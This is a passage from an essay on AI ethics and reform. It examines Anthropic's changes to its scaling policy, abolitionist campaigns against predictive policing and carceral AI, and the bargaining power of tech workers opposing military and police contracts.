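The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund note that the exception for competition at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

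When Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, it gave three reasons besides the general problem of falling behind. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, government action had been slow because politicians prioritised competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

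Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a perverse incentive not to announce that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

The timing of the new policy will strengthen critics' suspicions. On 10 February, two weeks before it took effect, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a formal case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. In the new policy, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one, at which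 AI would compress two years of progress into one.

In an earlier, smaller example, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stricter security standard had to stop. It did this in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft. A critic will see a company loosening a requirement as it gets close to having to meet it. Anthropic could fairly reply that it had to get close to find out whether the requirement was sensible.

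Semafor reported that a board member defended the new policy as more flexible than tying the company to the mast. But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want to be released. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

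Anthropic retained some conditional promises. It says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It also says it will delay if all its competitors can make that argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise would apply in a close race with careless rivals. Beyond these promises, the company publishes goals and grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its filters against biological weapons.

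On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, although no rule required it to. The company wanted to improve its security and bring the model's behaviour closer to human intentions. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called the delay "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

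So Anthropic could slow down alone, nine months after saying it could not promise to. These positions are consistent, because the company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. But it is also free not to pause, and outsiders can no longer accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't, as they could have under the old policy.

The voluntary measures are also milder than the ones Amodei wants the law to require. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

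### What would count against the argument

A determined critic can explain all of this as absorption. If Anthropic drops a promise, the critic can say the promise was empty, and if it delays a model, the critic can call the delay good publicity. When Amodei first called for the industry to slow the "frontier" of AI, in September 2026, Trent wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that the word "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning a barrier against competitors. He may be right about the motive, but critics would have condemned a call to speed up as well. If nothing a company does can count against the absorption argument, we can't learn anything about a particular company from it.

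Some academic versions of the argument also settle the matter before looking at any case. In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani writes that until artificial general intelligence exists, work on algorithmic fairness and on aligning AI with human values can only be ethics washing. Steinhoff also regards AI ethics as ethics washing but doubts that this fully explains it, partly because audiences are not so easily fooled. He argues that AI ethics serves the economic needs of data-intensive companies more directly.

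A testable version of the argument would predict that companies keep reforms only while they cost little. A reform would count against this prediction if it cost a company serious revenue, changed the practice people had objected to, and survived a change of circumstances that gave managers a good reason to abandon it. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than the managers could enforce the reform.

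Google's weapons pledge may have contributed to its loss of the JEDI contract, but Google later dropped the pledge. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause before any competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. It has kept its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but it says it could implement those at reasonable cost, as the theory that firms keep cheap reforms predicts.

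The company lost a major customer when it refused to drop the two exceptions for the Pentagon. This refusal is the best counterexample so far to the claim that companies never make costly reforms, though it is less than a year old. People who object to all military AI could still say that the practice they oppose continued.

The training delay is harder to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay, eleven days after they began trading. One day's price change is weak evidence, especially as Nolan reports that rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. But if investors reward caution, the delay may not have been much of a sacrifice. Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Extending it while a competitor released a better model would be a much harder test.

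Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He can hold that view without accusing Anthropic of absorbing reform, because a sincere reform can still be much too small.

Competition may also spread reforms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, but it fits the spread of safety frameworks to eleven other developers. The same process could also weaken reforms, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's February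 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepts that companies use the language of ethics to resist regulation, but she warns critics against dismissing ethics altogether. She calls this dismissal "ethics bashing", which happens when people reduce moral philosophy to the boards and voluntary schemes that companies set up, or treat it as a rival to political organising. In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan (2022) sees ethics bashing as a larger wave of criticism than the general backlash against technology companies that came before it.

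Bietti treats ethics as a way to work out which policies are right, including whether companies should regulate themselves at all. Critics who say firms absorb reform also rely on ethics when they say a fairer COMPAS would leave the real injustice in place, because they have to argue that jailing people based on a prediction is wrong even when the prediction is accurate.

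## The abolitionist case

Prison abolitionists want to end all imprisonment, including of people convicted of serious crimes. This goes further than objecting to jailing defendants because of a prediction. Abolitionists have spent decades arguing over which partial measures bring that goal closer and which make prisons harder to get rid of. Critics of AI have adopted both the aim and the arguments.

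### Why abolitionists distrust better prisons

The present prison abolition movement grew around Critical Resistance, an organisation that Angela Davis and other activists founded in 1997. Many abolitionists see their work as completing the campaign against slavery. After emancipation, Southern states leased convicts, most of them Black, to plantations and mines, and abolitionists trace today's prisons to that system. They oppose what they call the prison-industrial complex, which includes prisons, police and surveillance, along with the political and business interests that benefit from them.

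In *Are Prisons Obsolete?* (2003), Davis pointed out that prisons began as a reform. Quakers and others in eighteenth-century Philadelphia thought solitude in a cell would be kinder and more useful than whipping or hanging. The United States went on to imprison a larger share of its people than almost any other country. Davis thought a movement concerned only with improving prisons would lead the public to see no alternative to them.

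McLeod (2015) described prison abolition as gradual decarceration, in which other institutions take over the work that criminal law does now. This is harder to dismiss than a proposal to close every prison at once. For example, a city that sent mental health workers where it used to send police officers might need fewer cells.

Officials often ask abolitionists to be constructive. Thomas Mathiesen, a Norwegian sociologist who campaigned alongside prisoners from the 1960s, gave reasons to hesitate, two of which Akbar cites in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy*. A reform gives hope to people in difficulty, who may then come to defend the system that is hurting them. The system's representatives also press critics to be "positive" when the critics want to keep objecting. An activist who joins a prison's advisory board may well win longer visiting hours, but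 she will find it awkward to campaign for the prison's closure while serving on it.

Akbar's own example is the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which Democrats in Congress introduced in June 2020, during the protests over Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer. Many protesters wanted to defund the police. The bill banned chokeholds and racial profiling, but it also promoted body cameras and committed hundreds of millions of dollars to police forces. It passed the House but not the Senate. Akbar calls it theatre, meant to slow the protests and protect the legitimacy of the police. She may be right about some legislators' motives, but the police unions opposed the bill, which suggests they thought it would do more than protect their members.

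### Telling one reform from another

When deciding what to support now, most abolitionists look for non-reformist reforms, an idea that André Gorz, an Austrian-French socialist, developed in the 1960s for trade unions that were arguing over reform and revolution. Jacobin's *André Gorz’s Non-Reformist Reforms Show How We Can Transform the World Today* (2021) explains that he wanted these reforms to bring immediate gains and prepare for larger changes. He thought that a movement should choose them according to what people need, regardless of what is practical within the existing system, and that the people who demanded a reform should carry it out or control it. A pay rise would not be enough for Gorz if managers still ran the factory as before. A workers' committee with power over the speed of the assembly line would come closer, because its members would gain both relief and practice in running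 the factory.

Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022), in *Reforms for Radicals?*, drew on the work of Critical Resistance and other groups to turn the idea into five questions about a proposed measure. Does it shrink the system that does the harm? Does it point to a different way of organising public life? Does it shift power to the people most affected? Does it acknowledge and repair past harm? Does it improve the lives of the people most affected, or at least not make them worse?

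They applied the questions to police body cameras, which nearly half of US police agencies had bought by 2016. Cameras add to police budgets, and sales at Axon, the largest manufacturer, almost quadrupled between 2014 and 2018, to a reported $192 million. Their use also rests on the idea that police violence is the fault of individual officers whom a recording might catch. Police departments mostly adopted cameras without consulting residents and usually control the footage. Cameras do nothing to repair past harm, and an 18-month study of more than 2,000 officers found no discernible effect on complaints or the use of force. Stahly-Butts and Akbar add that police wearing cameras shot 991 people between January 2015 and early 2022. Without a comparison group, that number is weak evidence about the effect of cameras, but the study is good evidence that cameras did not deliver what their supporters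 had promised.

Campaigns against new jails do much better on these questions. In San Francisco, a coalition formed in 2013 to fight a jail that would have cost more than $200 million. The city's supervisors turned down an $80 million state grant for it, and officials agreed to look into paying for mental health services instead. In Los Angeles, another coalition stopped a $3.5 billion jail expansion in 2019. Seattle's campaigners failed to prevent a new youth jail, which opened in 2019. After the protests of 2020, the county promised to close it by 2025 but later postponed the closure.

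### From prisons to algorithms

Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, brought this tradition to a wide readership in technology with *Race After Technology* (2019). She coined the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequalities but seem more objective or progressive than earlier discriminatory systems. The term plays on Jim Crow, the segregation laws of the American South.

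Two apps she discusses illustrate the abolitionist distinction. Promise, a start-up with celebrity backing, sold counties an app for monitoring people released from jail. Appolition collected users' spare change and spent it on bail. Both got people out of jail, but Promise extended the authorities' supervision into their homes.

In the same year, Yeshimabeit Milner, founder of Data for Black Lives, called for the abolition of big data. She objected to the concentration of data in a few hands and its use as a political weapon, but she still wanted the people who need data most to have it.

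The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition campaigned against two programmes that the Los Angeles police introduced around 2010. PredPol forecast where crime would happen. LASER marked out zones for extra policing and listed "chronic offenders" for officers to watch. According to Inquest's *Carceral AI is here. It’s time to fight back*, the coalition found that a fifth of the people on the list had no previous contact with the police, and that nearly half were Black, in a city where fewer than one in ten residents is Black.

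Inquest also reports that six of the 21 people Los Angeles police killed in 2016 died in LASER zones. The police chose the zones because of gun crime there, so some of those deaths might have happened without the programme. The figures about the list are more damaging because they concern how the police used their own criteria.

The coalition wanted the city to end the programmes rather than make them more accurate. The police dropped LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. Inquest credits community organising, but the police chief said PredPol ended because of the pandemic's effect on his budget. That explanation would also have spared him from conceding anything to the campaigners.

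Chelsea Barabas, a researcher who worked at the MIT Media Lab, asked what data scientists should do when a court or police force invites them to build a fairer tool. In *Beyond Bias* (2019), she had agreed with critics that fairness research asks too narrow a question. She later developed an account of refusal, in which a researcher rejects the institution's framing of the problem and studies the institution instead. As an example, she and her colleagues built a risk assessment for judges. It used the same kind of statistics that courts apply to defendants to predict how likely a judge was to set unaffordable bail without due process. They wanted to show officials how it feels to be scored, and didn't intend courts to adopt the tool.

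By 2024 enough people were working on these questions to hold a workshop at the University of Pittsburgh on what they called carceral AI, meaning data-driven systems for policing, imprisoning and controlling people. The term covers face recognition, gunshot detectors, parole predictions and the software that assigns prisoners to security levels. Pruss, Molnar and 15 co-authors published a report on the workshop's themes, *Prediction and Punishment* (2024). They accept that reducing an algorithm's bias can sometimes lessen harm, but argue that a campaign for unbiased carceral AI concedes that police and prisons should have it. They also welcome some uses of AI, such as identifying police officers who hide their names.

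### A use, a company or AI itself

"Abolition" has at least three different objects in these debates, and the arguments for one don't automatically support the others.

The narrowest demand is to end a particular use of algorithms. *Abolish! Against the Use of Risk Assessment Algorithms at Sentencing* (Schwerzmann, 2021) argues that judges should stop using predictions when they sentence people. One of her objections is that a prediction flattens a person's life into an inescapable present. A reader could agree with her, support a ban on predictive policing too, and still believe in courts, police and large technology companies.

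Others want to end the companies, at least in their present form. Wendy Liu, a former software developer, argued in *Abolish Silicon Valley* (2020) that private ownership and the pursuit of profit corrupt technology, and that workers and the public should control it. Milner's demand is similar, because it concerns who holds the data. A publicly owned AI laboratory might satisfy both Liu and Milner, even if it trained models as large as Google's.

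Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, objects to AI itself. In *Resisting AI* (2022), he argued that machine learning sorts people by statistical patterns that neither they nor the operators can properly question, and that bureaucracies and authoritarian governments will use it to decide who gets help. He proposed workers' and people's councils that could reject AI systems and develop other ways of meeting the same needs.

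McQuillan has the hardest case to make because he has to explain why software that translates a letter belongs in the same category as software that denies someone a benefit, whereas Schwerzmann can rely on evidence about sentencing. McQuillan can answer that both kinds of software depend on the same companies, data centres and ways of thinking. That is a reason to worry about the industry, but it doesn't show that every application does harm.

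McFadden and Alvarez (2024) go further, telling AI researchers in *Performative Ethics From Within the Ivory Tower* that a truly equitable society would require abolishing capitalism, patriarchy, racism and other systems of oppression. An engineer who agreed would still have to decide whether to work on a particular police contract.

### Three ways to restrain predictive policing

Suppose a city's police pay a company for a daily map of the blocks where crime is most likely and a list of residents likely to commit it. The city council is considering an annual bias audit, a warrant requirement and a ban on buying such products. The five questions from Stahly-Butts and Akbar show large differences among these proposals, though they don't give each one a simple pass or fail.

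The audit would probably raise spending, since the city would pay the auditors as well as the vendor. Police could use the map and the list as widely as before unless a bad result forced them to stop. A good result would help the police chief defend the software at the next budget meeting. Residents would gain little power if the vendor kept its methods secret. Ugwudike (2022), in *Predictive Algorithms in Justice Systems and the Limits of Tech-Reformism*, notes that most of these products are proprietary and the people who appear in the predictions rarely have the skills or money to influence how the products are designed.

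Even evidence that a tool is biased might not help the abolitionists. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of a predictive policing tool, describes four ways people use evidence of the tool's bias. Some want to reform the police whose records produced the bias, for instance by spreading patrols more fairly. Others use the evidence to strengthen existing policing, reject the tool, or argue for repairing communities without the police.

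Still, an audit helped to end LASER. In March 2019 the inspector general for the Los Angeles police reported that officers had applied the criteria for "chronic offenders" inconsistently, and the department dropped the programme the next month. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had been organising against it for years and could use the findings at once. An audit that identifies people who were wrongly listed could also help them clear their records or get compensation, which would do more to repair the harm than body cameras do. Abolitionists who dismiss every audit as reformist would lose useful evidence.

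A warrant rule would hardly affect the map. Police don't normally need a judge's permission to drive down a public street, so they could keep sending patrols wherever the software suggested. The rule would matter for the list, which depends on information about particular people. If officers needed a warrant to add someone, they would have to persuade a judge that the person was probably involved in a past or ongoing crime. A prediction about next year can't establish that. A strict rule would therefore nearly abolish the list, but a loose one that accepted a high score as grounds for suspicion would let the police say that a judge had approved their surveillance.

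The rule would let a defendant's lawyer ask the judge to exclude evidence that police had gathered without a warrant. That protection is valuable, but each defendant would have to claim it separately, usually after an arrest. The rule would not give the neighbourhood any say over policing, and the police department would keep its funding.

A procurement ban does best on the first question. It would end the contract, and the council would say publicly that the city should not police people by prediction. Santa Cruz, California, which began testing PredPol in 2011, banned predictive policing in 2020 unless the council approved an exception. But a ban on buying software may still allow free trials, donated products or systems built by the department's own analysts. The police may also spend the savings on more patrol cars.

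Residents might notice no difference from a ban on predictive policing software unless it is drafted to include further provisions. A council could ban the practice of ranking people or places by predicted crime, whoever makes the software, and move the contract money to services that residents choose. It could also give residents seats on a body with the power to inspect what the police use. With these provisions, the ban would meet Gorz's condition that people control the reforms they have demanded.

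Organisers may also struggle to win support for the people on police crime-prediction lists. *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance* (2025) describes a common belief that people in the criminal justice system deserve surveillance. To support a ban on predicting crime, voters would have to defend neighbours whom the police have already described as dangerous.

### Objections from legal scholars

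Daniel Fryer, who is sympathetic to much of the movement, thinks abolitionists should give up the distinction between reformist and non-reformist reforms. In *Reforming Abolition*, Fryer gives the example of ending cash bail, which would free people whom courts jail because they are poor, but might also make the system look fairer when it imprisons them after trial. Fryer also cites Akbar's own example of a 5 per cent cut to a police budget. One group may support the cut as a step towards having no police, and another as a way to restore trust in them. If the same cut can be either kind of reform, the label mostly describes the campaigners' aims rather than the cut itself.

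Fryer also has a moral objection. In 2014 Californians voted for Proposition 47, which reduced some felonies to misdemeanours and led to the resentencing and release of almost 4,700 people within three years. The abolitionist geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore opposed it because it reinforced the idea that other prisoners deserved to be there. Fryer can't see why those 4,700 people should have stayed in prison for the sake of a goal that abolitionists admit they may never reach.

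Stahly-Butts and Akbar say that no reform satisfies all five of their questions. The fifth is whether a measure improves people's lives, so the release of 4,700 prisoners should count heavily in favour of Proposition 47. But they also criticise reforms that help only people accused of non-violent offences. These questions help identify what is at stake in such a choice but don't settle it. Fryer's argument on Proposition 47 seems stronger to me, since the people it left in prison were no worse off and the campaign for them could continue.

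Fryer would judge allies more by their reasons than by their final aims. Some libertarians want to abolish public police because they want a smaller state, and they will vote against the housing and health care that abolitionists want in place of police. He warns that politicians tend to act on only part of a demand. In the 1970s, Black leaders in the United States called for tougher penalties together with investment in jobs, schools and health, but they got only the penalties. A city that cancels its crime-prediction contract and then cuts its youth services has similarly acted on only part of what abolitionists demand.

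In *Abolition by Algorithm*, Peter Salib (2025) proposes using predictive algorithms to empty the prisons. He agrees with abolitionists that prison and policing do grave harm that reforms can't remove. He would have the state score each prisoner's risk of committing further crimes and release the lowest-risk prisoners first, stopping when another release would increase crime. Drawing on existing research, he suggests that one algorithm from 2018 could reduce pretrial jailing by between 18.5 and 41.9 per cent. A newer one could allow the release of at least half, and perhaps 80 per cent, of prisoners eligible for parole. Police might also make 42 to 88 per cent fewer street stops and still find as much dangerous contraband.

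Salib argues that the usual measures of fairness would misjudge a policy of using algorithms to reduce the prison population. In a hypothetical country, Black people are 12 per cent of the population and 33 per cent of the one million prisoners. If a fair share is 12 per cent, the country imprisons 210,000 more Black people than it should, which is 21 per cent of a million. If an algorithm reduced the prison population to 100,000, of whom 40 per cent were Black, the racial disparity would grow from 21 to 28 percentage points, but the excess would fall by 87 per cent, to 28,000 people. Salib calls this fall the policy's "bias-impact".

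The arithmetic is right, and anyone who audits only percentages should take it seriously. But it depends on a tenfold drop in imprisonment, which past algorithms have not produced. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Minding the Machines* (2024) points out that supporters promoted risk assessments as a cure for excessive imprisonment, and that the results have fallen far short. Inquest gives two examples. Pennsylvania spent nearly ten years developing a tool to divert people from prison, and it had no effect on sentencing. In Virginia, judges gave young and Black defendants harsher sentences than older and white defendants with the same score.

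Salib replies that these places adopted the wrong policies and probably the wrong algorithms, and that legislatures could correct most of the mistakes. A law that required judges to release everyone below a certain score would certainly have more effect than a score they could ignore. But the next legislature could lower the cut-off after one notorious murder, and the state would by then have a score for every prisoner. Another article in Inquest warns that if the laws are unjust, applying them more accurately will produce "optimized injustice".

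Much of this disagreement is about whether police and prisons prevent crime. Stahly-Butts and Akbar write that there is no evidence that they do. Salib cites many studies finding that serious crime rises after even moderate cuts, including a comparison of Newark, which laid off police officers in 2010, with Jersey City, which did not. Stahly-Butts and Akbar's claim is too strong. Abolitionists could more safely argue that other spending would prevent as much crime with less harm, but they would have to show this for each programme.

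Voters may stop supporting abolition before its results are clear. Salib reports that the share of Democrats who wanted to cut police funding fell from 41 per cent in June 2020 to 25 per cent in 2021, after homicides rose. San Francisco and other cities restored the money they had planned to cut.

The legal scholar Youngjae Lee is more concerned with how abolitionists treat people who nearly agree with them. He argues that abolitionists who describe reformers as agents of oppression risk losing allies, and may discourage progressives from taking part in early decisions about AI in criminal justice. Butler (2025) takes this tone in *The Reformist Trap*, a review of a colleague's 818-page history of punishment. He calls the book magisterial, "if magisterial means really long", and describes his colleague's hope for a humane legal standard as a fantasy.

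Mathiesen would have answered that critics who help to design a system make it easier to defend. Both dangers are real, and which is greater seems to depend on whether an authority has already decided to go ahead. A flat refusal may be enough to stop a system before that decision, but afterwards critics who refuse to take part leave the details to the police and the vendor. Harawa (2024) finds value in reform, abolition and the minimalist position between them, because each can reduce the suffering prisons cause.

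### When another supplier steps in

Ending one company's involvement rarely ends the practice. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica the year after Los Angeles dropped the software, and SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, later bought Geolitica's main tools. The Los Angeles police started a programme called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which Inquest describes as the old programmes under a new name. Military buyers also found replacements after Google left Project Maven and after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

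Police may not need a specialist supplier. At a 2024 National Academies workshop, Nancy La Vigne, then head of the US Justice Department's research agency, said that police would go on using data to decide where to send officers even without predictive algorithms. She thought it more important to specify what officers may do in response to a prediction, according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024). An abolitionist could accept her description and conclude instead that the patrols were always the real problem.

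Campaigners have done better when they persuaded the customer to withdraw. From 2014, Ramsey County in Minnesota planned to combine school and county records to predict which children would end up in the juvenile justice system. Officials presented this as a way to get help to families. Parents and local groups learned of the plan in 2018 and formed the Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm, and the county abandoned the project in 2019. No rival company could take over the work, because the county no longer wanted it or offered the data.

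Campaigners will rarely find an easier target than a county with an unfinished project and angry parents at its meetings. A federal agency is much harder to influence. In 2025 Congress approved about $170 billion for immigration enforcement, including $45 billion for detention centres, and that much money would attract plenty of replacements for any contractor that withdrew.

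## The case for worker organising

Worker organisers start with the company supplying a system, whereas abolitionists often try to persuade the customer to withdraw. The supplier can't deliver the system unless enough people are willing to build and maintain it. An ethics office can tell executives that a contract is wrong, but it can usually do nothing more if they sign it anyway. Employees can make the contract more expensive by refusing to do the work.

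*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) compares an in-house ethicist with a company lawyer. Both work for the firm, but the lawyer has to stay within laws the firm didn't write. An AI ethicist has far fewer outside rules to cite, so once managers overrule her, she can only press the point as any other employee would. Google's remaining ethics researchers did this in December 2020, when they sent Sundar Pichai a list of demands that included Timnit Gebru's reinstatement.

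### From a complaint to a collective action

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide the reporting of a harm into three steps: identification, the governance decision and the response. They focus on harms that can occur even when the software works as designed, so better testing won't settle the argument.

Suppose an engineer working on the drone software learns that the army plans to choose targets with it. She has identified a possible harm through her job, though an ethicist might also have found it through an audit. Managers, who may consult the ethicists, then make the governance decision about whether the company accepts that there is a harm and whether an existing rule covers it. If everyone agrees about the problem, the response is practical, such as engineers changing the product or data labellers redoing their labels. If managers dismiss the complaint or offer a remedy that staff think inadequate,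 an employee can give up, blow the whistle alone or act with colleagues.

Managers are least likely to accept a complaint that threatens a profitable product. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied 25 collective actions over AI that the press reported between 2010 and 2020, and ten of them opposed particular corporate contracts.

Workers can also make a harm harder to deny by acting together. In 2020 British Uber drivers sued the company in the Netherlands for using an algorithm to dismiss drivers. Individual drivers had complained but had not persuaded Uber that it had done anything wrong. The lawsuit brought together more than a thousand dismissals going back two years, which the company could not easily explain as isolated mistakes.

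### Three grounds for a say

Employers expect staff to have views on pay, but staff who want a say in how a customer uses the product need some further justification. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that they offer three. They may be subject to the system themselves, claim some control over the product of their labour, or know the system better than the people in charge of it.

Delivery riders in China could make the claim of subjection, which is morally the strongest of the three because the people complaining are the ones in danger. They showed that the apps of Meituan and Ele.me, the country's two largest food delivery platforms, sent them the wrong way down one-way streets to save time. The China Labour Bulletin, which monitors labour disputes, recorded 45 strikes by food delivery drivers in 2019, some of them about pay. An engineer in London who works on drone software can't make this claim,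 but some engineers come close by identifying with the people affected. When 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to drop the Seattle police as a customer in 2020, they wrote that they had witnessed or suffered police violence at protests.

Engineers more often object to how a customer will use what they have made. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found this claim, based on the product of workers' labour, in 15 of the 25 actions. They found claims based on subjection in 11 and on close knowledge in eight, and some actions combined them. All four protests by Google and Microsoft staff against US military work relied only on the product of their labour. Data labellers can make the same claim. In one case, they objected to tagging photographs of people undressed at home, who might not have known a camera was there.

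Thaa's *Tech Workers Against Big Tech* helps explain why engineers feel so strongly about this. She interviewed 17 software workers in Germany and Switzerland in 2020 and 2021, and most said making something useful to other people was one of their main motivations.

If employees claim to own the product, their employer can fairly answer that a bricklayer doesn't choose who lives in the house. But employees can appeal to responsibility instead. Someone who knowingly helps build a weapon is partly responsible for what it does, which is a good reason to let her refuse the work. It is a weaker reason to let her stop willing colleagues from doing it, especially when the customer is an elected government.

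Close knowledge of a system is most persuasive in disputes about whether it will work. In 1986, 14 employees of the telephone company AT&T and 30 outside computer scientists wrote to President Reagan about the software for "Star Wars", his planned defence against ballistic missiles. They argued that such a large program would inevitably contain errors and that nobody could test it fully. Their expertise gave them much more authority on that question than it would have on whether the United States ought to have a missile shield.

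### Scarce skills and costly concessions

An employer can accept all three claims and still not act on them. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) took its account of bargaining power from labour economics, in which each side is stronger the more a breakdown in talks would hurt the other and the less it would suffer itself. By that standard, AI researchers were in a strong position. Specialists with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year because companies could not find enough of them. Large technology companies also had products that needed constant maintenance and consumers whose opinion mattered to them.

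Belfield quoted DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had advised researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with a company's aims. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left an employer over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all tech workers. But few AI workers had a union, and non-disclosure agreements discouraged many from speaking publicly, even after they left.

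Belfield warned that universities and online courses might produce enough new specialists to weaken this position. Automation now threatens it too, and Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) describes tech workers' power as much reduced. But Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI's rebellion phase* that a small group of elite researchers has extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading companies, which can't build better models without them.

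These researchers can threaten to leave without anyone's help, so they may see little need for a union. But according to *Passing the structure test* (House and Gray, 2026), the American union organiser Jane McAlevey thought that a highly valued employee might be able to protect her own salary but not win a limit on class sizes or a minimum number of staff. Similarly, a star researcher could probably get herself moved off a military project, but she would normally need her colleagues' help to end it.

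*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) quotes McAlevey's rule that "High concession costs require high power". A vocal minority of janitors could win demands that cost their employers little, but nurses who want a hospital to employ more nurses per patient may have to strike, because that demand is very expensive.

### When a letter is enough

This example uses invented figures to apply the rule to an AI contract. Suppose 3,000 employees sign a letter against a military contract, and managers think there is a 50 per cent chance of serious action if they ignore it. In that case they expect 20 specialists to resign, at a cost of $600,000 each in recruitment and lost work, or $12 million in all. They also expect to lose $6 million from a delay to another product and to spend $2 million on outside engineers to replace staff who refuse to work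 on the contract. The total is $20 million, so the expected cost of ignoring the letter is $10 million.

A small contract would bring $4 million in profit and a 10 per cent chance of follow-on work worth another $20 million, for an expected value of $6 million. If employees write a letter threatening a loss of $10 million, a firm that cares only about money will drop the contract. A large contract would bring $100 million and a 25 per cent chance of follow-on work worth $400 million, for an expected value of $200 million. The firm will keep this contract despite the same letter, because employees would have to threaten a loss 20 times as large to change its decision.

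| Invented case | Profit from the contract | Expected profit from follow-on work | Expected cost of ignoring the letter | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small contract | $4m | $2m | $10m | Drop it |
| Large contract | $100m | $100m | $10m | Keep it |
| Small contract that may lead to a large one | $4m | $100m | $10m | Keep it |
| Small contract, but managers see only a 10 per cent chance of action | $4m | $2m | $2m | Keep it |

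The third case resembles Project Maven. Google's Maven contract was worth about $9 million, but Boag and colleagues note that many people saw it as a trial run for the far larger JEDI contract. Google still let Maven lapse, so its managers either feared a damaging revolt or doubted that the project would win them JEDI.

The fourth case shows how a letter can fail once managers stop expecting it to lead to further action. According to Boag and colleagues, a vocal 1 to 3 per cent of a company's workers could sometimes win in 2017 and 2018 by creating bad publicity. Companies then learned to wait for the publicity to pass. In February 2019, 290 of Microsoft's more than 130,000 employees, about 0.2 per cent, signed a letter against a $479 million army contract, but Microsoft kept it.

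Replacement costs matter just as much. If the firm in the example could replace each specialist for $200,000, the expected cost of ignoring the letter would fall from $10 million to $6 million, which is the value of the small contract.

Real managers may also worry that one concession will encourage further demands, or that the customer will retaliate, as the Pentagon did against Anthropic. Both worries would make a contract harder to stop. But some managers may agree with the letter, and a few signatures might give them the excuse they wanted to stop the contract.

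### Winning over the unconvinced

Employees who want to stop a large contract need more people, and McAlevey thought most campaigns made the mistake of looking for them among people who already agreed. In Current Affairs' *Jane McAlevey on How To Organize for Power* (2019), she distinguished organising from mobilising. Mobilising means getting existing supporters to turn up. A group with 100,000 supporters might bring 300 of them to one protest and, with better publicity, 4,000 to the next, which feels like progress even though the group has gained no supporters. Organising means winning over people who are undecided or hostile, so that the group has many more supporters to call on later.

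Circulating an open letter among like-minded colleagues is mobilising. An organiser would begin by listing everyone in the workplace, including people who would ignore the letter, and then look for what McAlevey called organic leaders, the people others already trust. They are often not the activists who come to every meeting, and some oppose the union. Boag and colleagues suggest asking staff whom they go to when a manager gives them a task they don't know how to do. If several people on a team name the same engineer, the organiser needs to talk to that engineer, probably more than once.

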